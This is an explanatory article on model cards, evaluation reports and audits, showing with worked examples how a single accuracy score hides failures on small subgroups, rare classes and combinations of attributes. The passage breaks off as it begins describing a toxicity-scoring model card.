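# Model cards, evaluation reports and audits: testing AI models subgroup by subgroup

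## Model scores, leaderboards and model cards

A model card is a short document that developers publish alongside a trained AI model. It covers what they built the model for, how they tested it and how well it did, ideally with separate results for the different people, recording conditions or tasks it will be used with. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Until then, people compared models mainly by a score over a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023).

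### Training, testing and ranking

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs on the training examples are close to the right answers. A high score on those examples proves little, because a model can memorise them. Developers therefore set aside some labelled examples before training, called the held-out test set, and score the finished model on them.

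A model's score also depends on where the test cases come from. The guidance paper *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, on cases from the same population as the training data, from external validation, on cases from another place, period or setting. A hospital thinking of buying a model trained elsewhere needs external validation.

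When many developers score their models on the same test set, somebody usually publishes a leaderboard, a table that ranks the models by result. Each model typically gets one aggregate score, which makes comparison easy but is less reliable than it looks. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) cites Stanford's HELM Capabilities project, whose researchers found that model providers, benchmark makers and third-party leaderboards could publish substantially different or even conflicting results.

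### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a model classifies X-rays as either showing a fracture or not. The test set holds 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which actually show a fracture. The model flags 80 of those 100 and raises 45 false alarms. Every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the image | 80 true positives | 45 false positives | 125 |
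| Model does not flag it | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The common measures are fractions of these counts. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, specificity and precision (which medical papers call positive predictive value).

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real fractures that the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
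- Specificity is the share of fracture-free images that the model correctly leaves alone: 855 of 900, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really show a fracture: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%.

Sensitivity matters most to a patient with a broken wrist, while a doctor looking at a flagged image wants to know the precision. Model cards often give the same information as error rates. The false negative rate is the share of real fractures missed (20%), and the false positive rate is the share of fracture-free images flagged (5%). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged images that show no fracture (36%), and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged images that do show one (about 2.3%).

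Some researchers combine precision and sensitivity into a single figure called F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is about 0.71 here. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it for medical use. They checked 32 measures against two requirements. A wrong model should not score better than a correct one on average, and the measure should have a clear purpose, either statistical or practical. Only F1 failed both.

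All these figures hold for one setting of the model. Most models of this kind produce a score, often a probability, and someone chooses the threshold that turns it into a yes or no. That threshold, with its sensitivity and specificity, is the operating point. Monaghan and colleagues show the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity with data on 2,162 men who had a biopsy for prostate cancer, using a blood marker adjusted for prostate size. A cutoff of 0.08 caught 98% of the significant cancers but correctly cleared only 16% of the men without one. Raising the cutoff to 0.15 increased specificity to 57% but reduced sensitivity to 72%. At 0.05, sensitivity was 99.6% and specificity was 3%.

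Which of these is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which cannot be determined statistically. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to choose advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

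The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In the X-ray example, the 100 fractures and 900 other images form 90,000 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the fracture gets the higher score (a tie counts as half). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91 on 894 women whose data were not used to develop it.

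Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when the scores are badly off. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The AUC does not measure calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the patients it gives a 30% risk will have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues want a calibration plot published next to every AUC, and they do not accept any AUC value as a cutoff for calling a model useful.

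Prevalence is the share of cases that are truly positive, which is 10% in the X-ray example. Sensitivity depends only on the fractures and specificity only on the other images, so in principle neither changes when fractures become rarer, but precision does. If the same model reads 10,000 X-rays and 100 of them show fractures, it still finds 80, but it also raises false alarms on 5% of the 9,900 other images, or 495. Precision drops from 64% to about 14%, while accuracy rises slightly to just under 95%. Monaghan and colleagues add that differences between populations can, in practice, shift sensitivity and specificity too.

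### What goes into a model card

Mitchell and colleagues, all but one of them at Google, wrote that documentation for released models, where it existed at all, gave very little information about performance, intended uses or pitfalls. Systematic errors had come to light only after release, when the people they affected complained. One was Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, whose face commercial recognition systems failed to detect. The proposed remedy was a record of one or two pages, for readers ranging from engineers choosing between models to people on the receiving end of a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek redress. It has nine sections:

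1. Model details: who developed the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses they rule out, such as running a text classifier on passages that are too short for it.
3. Factors: properties that may change performance, including groups of people, instruments such as the camera, and surroundings such as poor light.
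4. Metrics: the measures and thresholds, the reasons for choosing them, and how the developers estimated uncertainty.
5. Evaluation data: the test sets, why the developers picked them, and how they prepared them.
6. Training data: the same detail where possible, or at least the distribution over groups when the data are proprietary.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors.
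8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, foreseeable harms, and steps taken against them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: whatever remains, such as groups missing from the test data.

Much of this is ordinary product documentation. The quantitative analyses set the proposal apart, and the paper includes them in two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments. The authors left developers a good deal of freedom. They said the list was not exhaustive, and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Google, Nvidia and Salesforce have since adopted cards for some of their public models, according to Bhat and colleagues. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, has also adopted them. It displays each model's description file under the label "Model Card" but does not check the contents.

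### Precedents in electronics, cars and medicine

Mitchell and colleagues borrowed the idea of model cards from older industries such as electronics, where manufacturers supply datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions. Machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting results.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* uses car safety as an example of what testing on one kind of body can miss. It notes that dummies with typical female characteristics were introduced only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. US safety tests still use dummies based on a male body, according to Michigan Public's *The female crash test dummy has been a long time coming* (2025), and the small "female" dummy added in the early 2000s was a scaled-down male one. In November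 2025 the US government approved the design of a dummy modelled on a woman's body, but it will start using the dummy in its safety ratings only in 2027–2028.

Linder, Kullgren and Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, concluded that crash tests with a dummy of one sex alone give an inadequate picture of the other. They put an average-sized female dummy and an average-sized male dummy through rear impacts at 16 km/h, using two car seats that had protected women's and men's necks unequally in real crashes. The dummies moved in noticeably different ways.

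It is harder to say how much of the injury gap comes from the tests. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that women's risk of a moderate or worse injury in a frontal crash is 46% higher than men's. But it found that the gap in deaths, 18% overall, shrinks to 2.9% for vehicles from 2015 to 2020. The gap narrowed before any official US test used the new dummy, so the choice of dummy cannot fully explain it.

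Drug regulation is the closest legal parallel. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998) requires companies seeking approval for a drug to present its safety and effectiveness by gender, age and race. The agency had asked for such breakdowns for years, but about half the time companies were still not analysing their data consistently for subgroup differences. The rule covers only data that a company has already collected, and it doesn't require new studies or a minimum number of participants from any group. Two commenters raised objections that apply equally to model cards. One called the proposal "relatively meaningless" because of these limits, and the other feared that analysing subgroups would produce false positives, meaning differences that are due to chance.

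Compliance was slow. *Women's Health* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed 36 applications and found that the summary documents lacked the required results by sex in about a third of cases. In August 2011, thirteen years after the rule took effect, the FDA told GAO that subgroup analyses had become routine. In its 2001 report, GAO also interpreted the rule as requiring companies to present these figures, not to analyse them. The US health department (HHS) takes a stricter view. Its *Women and Minorities Guidance Requirements* (2025) describes the rule as letting the FDA turn away any application that fails to analyse safety and efficacy properly by sex.

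### Cards, reports and audits

A model card covers one AI model, whereas a system card covers a whole AI system, often several models working together on a task. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, makes this distinction in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Researchers at Meta argued for system cards in 2022. They observed that the same image classifier might help to catch harmful posts in one product and to recommend posts in another, and that a card about the classifier alone would not show the difference.

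Companies use the term "system card" loosely. The AI Research Center compares OpenAI's card for GPT-5, a product that routed each request to one of several models, with Anthropic's cards, which cover a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Readers have to check what "system" means in each card.

An evaluation report records one or more tests, including what the testers examined, which data and methods they used, and what they found. The AI Research Center gives the example of a reported accuracy of 82%, which is incomplete without details such as the model and dataset versions, the input format, the scoring method and the date. An audit is an activity, though it usually ends in a document. The auditor plans an investigation of a model in the setting where people use it, looks for failures, ranks the risks and recommends action. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy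 Report* describes how documentation and access make independent evaluations, including audits, possible, and how these evaluations feed into consequences such as liability and regulation. Developers can also audit their own models, but this does not give the same assurance as an outsider's examination.

For the fracture model, the developer would put the 80% sensitivity, the 95% specificity and the intended use in the model card. The system card would cover the hospital software around the model, including the threshold and whether a radiologist sees every image. The evaluation report would document the 1,000 X-rays, where they came from and who decided which ones showed a fracture. An auditor would check whether the 20 missed fractures have something in common and judge how much harm such misses could do at that hospital. The auditor would then recommend what to change.

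Developers usually write the card themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that its usefulness and accuracy therefore "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, deliberate or not. They wanted other checks alongside the card, such as third-party audits, "adversarial testing" (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and better ways for users to report problems.

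## How a single score hides failures on small subgroups and rare classes

The fracture model missed 20 of the 100 fractures in its test set, so its sensitivity was 80%. Because that figure is an average over the whole test set, it would be the same whether the misses were spread evenly across all patients or were mostly fractures in small children. In the second case, the model would be close to useless for small children.

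### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

When every test case belongs to exactly one subgroup, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the subgroup accuracies, and each subgroup's weight is its share of the test set:

overall accuracy = (share of subgroup 1 × accuracy in subgroup 1) + (share of subgroup 2 × accuracy in subgroup 2) + …

A single accuracy score hides failures on small subgroups because each subgroup contributes only its accuracy times its share of the test set. A subgroup with 2% of the cases can therefore change the overall score by at most two percentage points, however badly the model does on it.

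Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 cases, of which 200 belong to a small subgroup.

| | Large subgroup (9,800 cases) | Small subgroup (200 cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97%, 294 errors | 60%, 80 errors | 96.3%, 374 errors |
| Model B | 95.5%, 441 errors | 93%, 14 errors | about 95.5%, 455 errors |

A leaderboard that ranks by overall accuracy puts A first. But A makes 80 errors in the small subgroup and B makes 14, so a member of that subgroup is almost six times as likely to get a wrong answer from A. B makes 147 more errors than A in the large subgroup, so it isn't better for everyone.

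A's lead also depends on the mix of cases. A is 1.5 points better on the large subgroup and 33 points worse on the small one, so the models tie when the small subgroup makes up about 4.3% of the cases. At a hospital where the small subgroup makes up 10%, A would get 93.3% of cases right and B about 95.3%.

The same formula limits how badly a model can do on a subgroup. No subgroup can contain more errors than the whole test set, so its share times its error rate is at most the overall error rate. Dividing by the share gives the bound:

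error rate in the subgroup ≤ overall error rate ÷ share of the subgroup

A's overall error rate is 3.74%, so its error rate on a subgroup with 10% of the cases can be no higher than 37.4%. For a subgroup with 2% of the cases, there is no such limit. A's 374 errors could include all 200 cases in that subgroup, and the overall accuracy would still be 96.3%. In general, a model could fail on every case in any subgroup whose share of the cases is smaller than the overall error rate, so even a model with 99% accuracy could fail on every case in a subgroup with less than 1% of the cases.

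This bound allows for every conceivable subgroup, including the uninformative one made up of exactly the cases the model got wrong. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) consider only subgroups that depend on chosen attributes, such as age. Their procedure first estimates how performance varies with those attributes, then works out the performance on the worst subgroup of a given size. The method covers combinations of attributes. Testers don't have to list the subgroups beforehand, but someone still has to choose and record the attributes.

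### Rare classes

The positive and negative cases in a test set are also subgroups, and accuracy is the average of their scores, weighted by size: prevalence times sensitivity, plus the share of negatives times specificity. For the fracture model, that is 10% × 80% + 90% × 95%, or 93.5%. If 1% of cases are positive, sensitivity has a weight of 1%. A program that always answers "no" then has 99% accuracy, with 100% specificity and zero sensitivity.

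A program that never flags anything can even have higher accuracy than a useful one. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a detector for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a specificity of 97%. If 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, false alarms alone limit the detector's accuracy to about 97%, while a program that flags nothing scores 99%. But one in eight of the images the detector flags shows a collapsed lung, compared with one in a hundred of all images, so it can help a hospital that wants a radiologist to see the most urgent X-rays first.

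Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, removes this distortion. The program that always outputs "no" gets 50%, the same as a coin toss. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compared experienced intensive-care doctors with language models that accept images. On findings related to collapsed lungs, the models' mean balanced accuracy was 0.500 for both good and poor images. The doctors averaged 0.773 on good images and 0.986 on poor ones, an unexpected order that probably reflects the small number of positive cases. The gap between doctors and models was clearest on measures that account for class imbalance.

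### Macro-averages and worst-subgroup scores

A macro-average gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. Balanced accuracy is the simplest example. A worst-subgroup score keeps only the lowest result. Model B is far ahead of Model A on both measures, with a macro-average and worst-subgroup score of about 94% and 93%, compared with 78.5% and 60% for A.

A model's accuracy on its worst group can be far below its average. Researchers built Waterbirds, a standard test, by pasting pictures of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training images appear on water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 90.7% after standard training, but only 64.9% in the worst group. In a version whose training images contain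 no exceptions to the pattern, the figures are 74.8% and 46.4%.

Readers have to check what "average" means in such results. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights each group by its size in the training data, while *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) counts all groups equally. For each attribute, the 2026 paper splits the test cases into four groups, based on their class and whether they have the attribute. It takes the lowest of the four accuracies, then averages these minimums over all the attributes. Better results for other attributes can therefore hide a very low result for one, even in a figure labelled "worst".

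Neither the macro-average nor the worst-subgroup score can reveal failures in a group that nobody has labelled, and both depend on how testers define the subgroups. Splitting one of two subgroups in half, for example, raises its combined weight in the macro-average from a half to two thirds. A macro-average can also hide a failure if there are enough groups: nine at 95% and one at 50% average 90.5%. The worst-subgroup score ignores every group but one, so a model that scored 61% in both subgroups would beat A on this score.

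*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that the worst-subgroup score also tends to fall as the number of groups grows. If a model is truly 90% accurate in every group and is tested on 50 cases from each, the lowest of 4 group scores will average about 86% by chance alone, and the lowest of 64 about 79%. It is therefore unfair to compare worst-subgroup scores between tests with different numbers of groups. The paper suggests averaging the lowest few scores, such as the bottom three, which gives a steadier figure.

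A subgroup's score also depends on the model's operating point, which sets the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines a method that adjusts a model's decisions after training. On average, the method reduced accuracy in the worst group by 13.3 points, but balanced accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. The paper treats the smaller figure as the more cautious reading, because much of the apparent harm came from a change in this trade-off.

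### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

In the best-known medical example, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied an existing neural network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). The X-rays are labelled for 14 conditions, including collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether the image showed a drain.

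The AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the easier cases dominated the overall figure. (The three AUCs need not fit the weighted-average formula, because an AUC compares pairs of images, and a pair can combine an image with a drain and one without.)

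A drain is a treatment, not a sign of the disease, so patients who have one are already receiving care. An untreated collapsed lung can kill. The model was therefore weakest on the patients who most needed a detector, and a hospital or regulator that saw only the 0.87 score would not have known.

The paper calls this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unlabelled subtypes on which the model performs very differently. It describes three ways to find them: labelling subtypes in advance, reviewing errors by eye, and searching by algorithm. The paper describes the chest-drain case as extreme. It also reports a milder case, in which a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle.

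Newer models have mostly shown the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that learn from images paired with text. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with drains, using a prevalence-adjusted measure that combines precision and sensitivity. The sixth did no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs on a separate dataset.

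Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, examined how eight large pretrained image models handled the hardest cases, small collapsed lungs. The best model had an overall AUC of 0.96. When the researchers trained only a final layer on top of each model, two models detected more than 95% of the small collapsed lungs in patients with a chest tube, but all eight did no better than guessing in patients without one. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, sensitivity in patients without a tube rose to 72% for one model and 59% for another.

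The gap isn't always large. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a new final layer on MedCLIP, one of the models in Sourget's test, and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But their drain labels were unreliable. An algorithm had produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". Such mistakes could make the measured gap too large or too small.

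### How the weights decide a ranking

Leaderboards for language models usually average over benchmarks or kinds of question instead of groups of patients, but the arithmetic is the same. Someone has to set the weights, and equal weights are also a choice. *Position* (2026) ranks 22 models on five benchmarks from HELM Capabilities, the Stanford leaderboard, first by mean score and then by weakest score. The two orders were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement), but some models moved a long way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, dropped from fifth to twelfth because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Ranking by weakest score is also biased, because Omni-MATH was consistently the weakest benchmark and the result is close to a ranking on mathematics alone.

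On a voting site, the questions users happen to ask determine how much each topic counts towards the overall score. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from LMArena (now Arena), where users see two models' answers to their question and choose the better one. About 30% of the questions concerned software development or AI. More than a thousand were greetings such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner for 79% of these, which adds noise to the ranking.

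Jung and colleagues then sorted the questions by topic and ranked the models within each. The ranking for home maintenance was close to the overall ranking, with a correlation above 0.93. The correlation was only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

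Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, found similar shifts between language groups in about 89,000 votes from the same site. They argue that one global ranking mixes groups with conflicting preferences, and propose a small set of rankings instead. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability of winning. Five rankings together covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking.

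That comparison makes the portfolio look better than it is, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it. A ranking with wide gaps between the models, combined with its exact reverse, would cover almost every vote but wouldn't help a user. The researchers have better evidence for their main point. Splitting the votes by language separated the models' scores much more than splitting them at random, so the differences between groups are unlikely to be due to chance.

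Moondra and colleagues also mention Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within the groups reverses in the combined data. This can happen on a voting site, where different models may get different questions. Suppose model C wins 60% of its votes on programming and 40% of its other votes, while model D wins 55% and 35%. If 80% of D's votes concern programming but only 20% of C's do, D wins 51% overall and C only 44%. When all models answer the same questions, each subgroup has the same weight for every model, so a model with higher accuracy in every subgroup must also have higher accuracy overall.

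A leaderboard could at least show which leads hold across its subsets. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, tested this idea on tools that find the faulty part when a large software system breaks down. They ran 16 methods on 11 systems from three families of benchmarks. A leaderboard shows only the average lead of one method over another, so for each pair of published methods they also calculated the standard deviation of that lead across systems. Of the 15 leads larger than their standard deviation, 14 held on every system. Of the 8 smaller leads, 6 reversed on at least one system, though the reversal was statistically clear for only two of those pairs.

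Much of this pattern is arithmetic, since a lead that varies little compared with its size will rarely turn negative. The pattern also did not help predict which method would do better on a new system. Hu and colleagues left out one system at a time and ranked the methods on the rest. In 8 of 36 comparisons between neighbouring methods, the higher-ranked one did worse on the omitted system. This happened about as often when the lead was larger than the spread (4 of 19) as when it was not (4 of 17).

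### The case for one number

A table of subgroup results isn't enough to choose a single model when model A does better on some subgroups and model B on others. With dozens of subgroups, few models beat a close rival on all of them. Developers face the same problem throughout training, when they compare many versions of a model and keep the best.

Because long lists of scores are hard to compare, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose publishing a second number, Harmony, next to the average. Harmony runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model does about equally well across a benchmark's topics and no topic dominates. They calculated it for 36 models on 19 benchmarks, then removed overly similar questions so that overrepresented topics counted for less. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as the reading test BoolQ, but shifted substantially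 on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. A low value is a reason to distrust the average, but readers still have to look at the separate results to find the weak topics.

Another argument for reporting one number is that separate results give a model more chances to win by luck. The model with the highest score has usually been somewhat lucky, so its score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that the winning score was more than one percentage point too high on 7 of 14 benchmarks, and that several models shared the leading tier on 12. A developer who can choose among dozens of subgroup results will probably find one to advertise, and it will be based on fewer cases than the overall score. But the paper's results also weaken the case for a single ranking, because the top model often has no clear lead.

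The choice of public score affects where developers put their effort. Raising model A's accuracy from 60% to 93% in the small subgroup would prevent 66 errors, while raising it from 97% to 97.7% in the large subgroup would prevent about 69. A developer trying to climb a leaderboard based on overall accuracy would gain slightly more from the second improvement, even though the first would help a third of the small subgroup.

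The scoring rule also affects how easily developers can game a ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates the smallest share of a benchmark's tasks that a developer would have to target in training to move a model into first place. For models that were already competitive, targeting a few tasks was often enough. Among the top quarter of models, the hardest rule to game was the mean win rate, which averages the share of rivals a model beats on each task.

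Buyers who need one number could use accuracy in the worst group instead of overall accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* used worst-group accuracy to choose among versions of its model. Buyers could also set a minimum, for example by rejecting any model that scores below 90% in any subgroup and then taking the one with the highest overall accuracy. That rule favors B and is almost as simple as comparing overall accuracy alone.

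The right minimum and the right weight for each subgroup depend on what the model is for. Jung and colleagues therefore built a leaderboard that lets users choose the topics and their weights, and had ten people with experience of AI models try it. One participant, looking for a model to teach mathematics, removed the topics too advanced for the students. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate because it was based on too few votes. The researchers warn that users may also choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organisation's biases.

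## Breaking down results in a model card

A buyer can set a minimum score for every subgroup only if someone has measured the model's performance on each one. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card that lists these subgroup results under quantitative analyses. The earlier sections on factors, metrics and evaluation data cover most of the choices behind the results.

### From a list of factors to a table of results

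The developer first lists the characteristics of people, instruments and surroundings that could affect the model's performance. A face detector may do worse with some lenses or with the background blur that phones apply to portraits, and it often does worse in dim light or humid air. For the fracture model, the list might include the patient's age, the bone being examined, the make of X-ray machine and whether a cast covers part of the image.

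The most useful factors sometimes describe the conditions in an image rather than the people in it. Bhat and colleagues praise Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a detector of people, bags and faces. In the card, Nvidia warns that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden or cut off, and in the dark.

Developers usually can't test every factor that could affect a model's performance, because they can split a test set only by properties that somebody has recorded. The card therefore lists these relevant factors separately from the evaluation factors, which are the ones the developer reports. The developer explains any difference between the two. For example, skin type is relevant to face detection, but there may be no test set labeled by skin type. Without an explanation, a reader who finds no results by skin type can't tell whether the developer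 found no difference or didn't test for one.

Next, the developer chooses the measures. For models that answer yes or no, Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving all four error rates (false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission) and saying which ones the developer prioritized. Readers care about different errors, as when the operator of a surveillance system wants few missed people but the people under surveillance want few false alarms. The card also gives the decision threshold the model uses, and an online version could have a slider that shows the rates at other thresholds.

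The test data should include difficult cases. For example, if a model is meant for a workplace where the staff are much alike, Mitchell and colleagues suggest one test set that matches the staff and another with people who may be harder for the model, such as children, elderly people and visitors.

The developer then reports results for each factor separately (unitary results, in Mitchell and colleagues' terms) and for combinations of factors (intersectional results). Each figure should have a confidence interval, a range that shows how much chance could have affected it and widens as the subgroup shrinks. The number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin types give 12 unitary results but 48 combinations, so a test set of 2,000 faces would average only about 42 per combination.

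### Why combinations need their own results

Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases, 250 from each combination of age and sex, with these error rates:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| Men | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| Both sexes | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A card with only unitary results would show a 10% error rate for women, men, younger people and older people. Readers would conclude that age and sex make no difference, although the model is wrong four times as often for younger men as for older men.

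Real differences are rarely hidden so completely, but a model can still do worse on a combination of two factors than on either factor alone. A well-known example is Gender Shades, a test of three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall, as *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) recounts.

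The idea of intersectional testing comes from American law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that courts missed some discrimination against Black women because they considered race and sex separately. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from any direction, or from several at once, can injure the person in the middle.

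One of her cases was a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women brought against General Motors (GM) in St. Louis over its policy of laying off the newest workers first. The Eighth Circuit's appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), describes what happened. Before 1970 the plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor. The women who made seats and upholstery were all non-Black. GM hired 137 Black women for production work in 1973, and by the end of that year 155 of its roughly 8,500 employees were Black women. In January 1974, during a recession, it laid off workers hired after May 24, 1968. The workforce fell by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, but every Black woman in production except the janitor lost her job.

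The trial court said that the women could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim partly because GM had employed women for years, and it wanted to merge the race claim with another lawsuit. Crenshaw objected that the women in those earlier jobs were white, so their employment was not evidence of how GM had treated Black women. The overall layoff rate isn't good evidence either, because Black women were less than 2% of the workforce and losing nearly all of them could hardly change the rate.

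GM hired DeGraffenreid in June 1973 and laid her off seven months later. The dispute was about whether the seniority rules carried the effects of earlier discrimination forward. Mitchell and colleagues instead say that GM hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for the factory, so Black women like DeGraffenreid had no chance of a job. The appeals court said that it did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning, though it upheld part of the result on other grounds. None of this weakens the statistical case for looking at combinations of attributes such as race and sex.

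Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows the risk of looking only at a combination of factors. The court would not let the plaintiff represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. There were so few of them that promoting two more to supervisor would have produced the expected number, and the court did not accept the shortfall as proof. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting both intersectional and single-factor results. Single-factor results cover more cases, so they can reveal a problem that is too uncertain to establish in any one combination.

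### The smile detector

The first sample card by Mitchell and colleagues, from 2018, describes a neural network that classifies whether a person in a photo is smiling. The developers intended it for uses such as finding photos of smiling people, adding cartoon smiles and describing pictures to blind people, particularly by younger users. They ruled out using it to detect emotions because annotators had judged the smiles by appearance, not by what the person felt.

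The card's relevant factors were gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity, but its evaluation factors were only gender and age. The test photos came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures whose annotators had labelled people male or female and young or old by appearance. Among the card's caveats, the developers noted that the evaluation left out race and skin type and included only two genders.

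The model card reports all four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, where they were between 4% and 14%. Its 95% confidence intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rates to see how much they vary.

Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their smiles. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than the other groups, so when the model labeled an older man as smiling, it was much more likely to be wrong.

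The false discovery rate for older men in CelebA may be higher simply because they smiled less. Like precision, this rate gets worse when positive cases are rarer. Readers can check this explanation against the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on how common positive cases are. This is a good reason to publish all four error rates.

Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience. They thought it would be most useful where finding smiles matters more than identifying faces without them, as in an app that picks out "fun moments". This example is awkward because such an app shows people the photos that the model has flagged, and the share of mistakes would be highest among flagged photos of older men.

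The test was also easy, since the developers had trained the model on other photos from the same celebrity collection. They described their choice of data as a basic proof of concept. A company planning to use the model on family snapshots would need to test it again.

### The toxicity scorer

The second card covers the toxicity model of Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The model estimates how likely people are to find an online comment toxic, meaning so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might drive them out of the discussion. Jigsaw developed it in 2017 to help human moderators, not to replace them.

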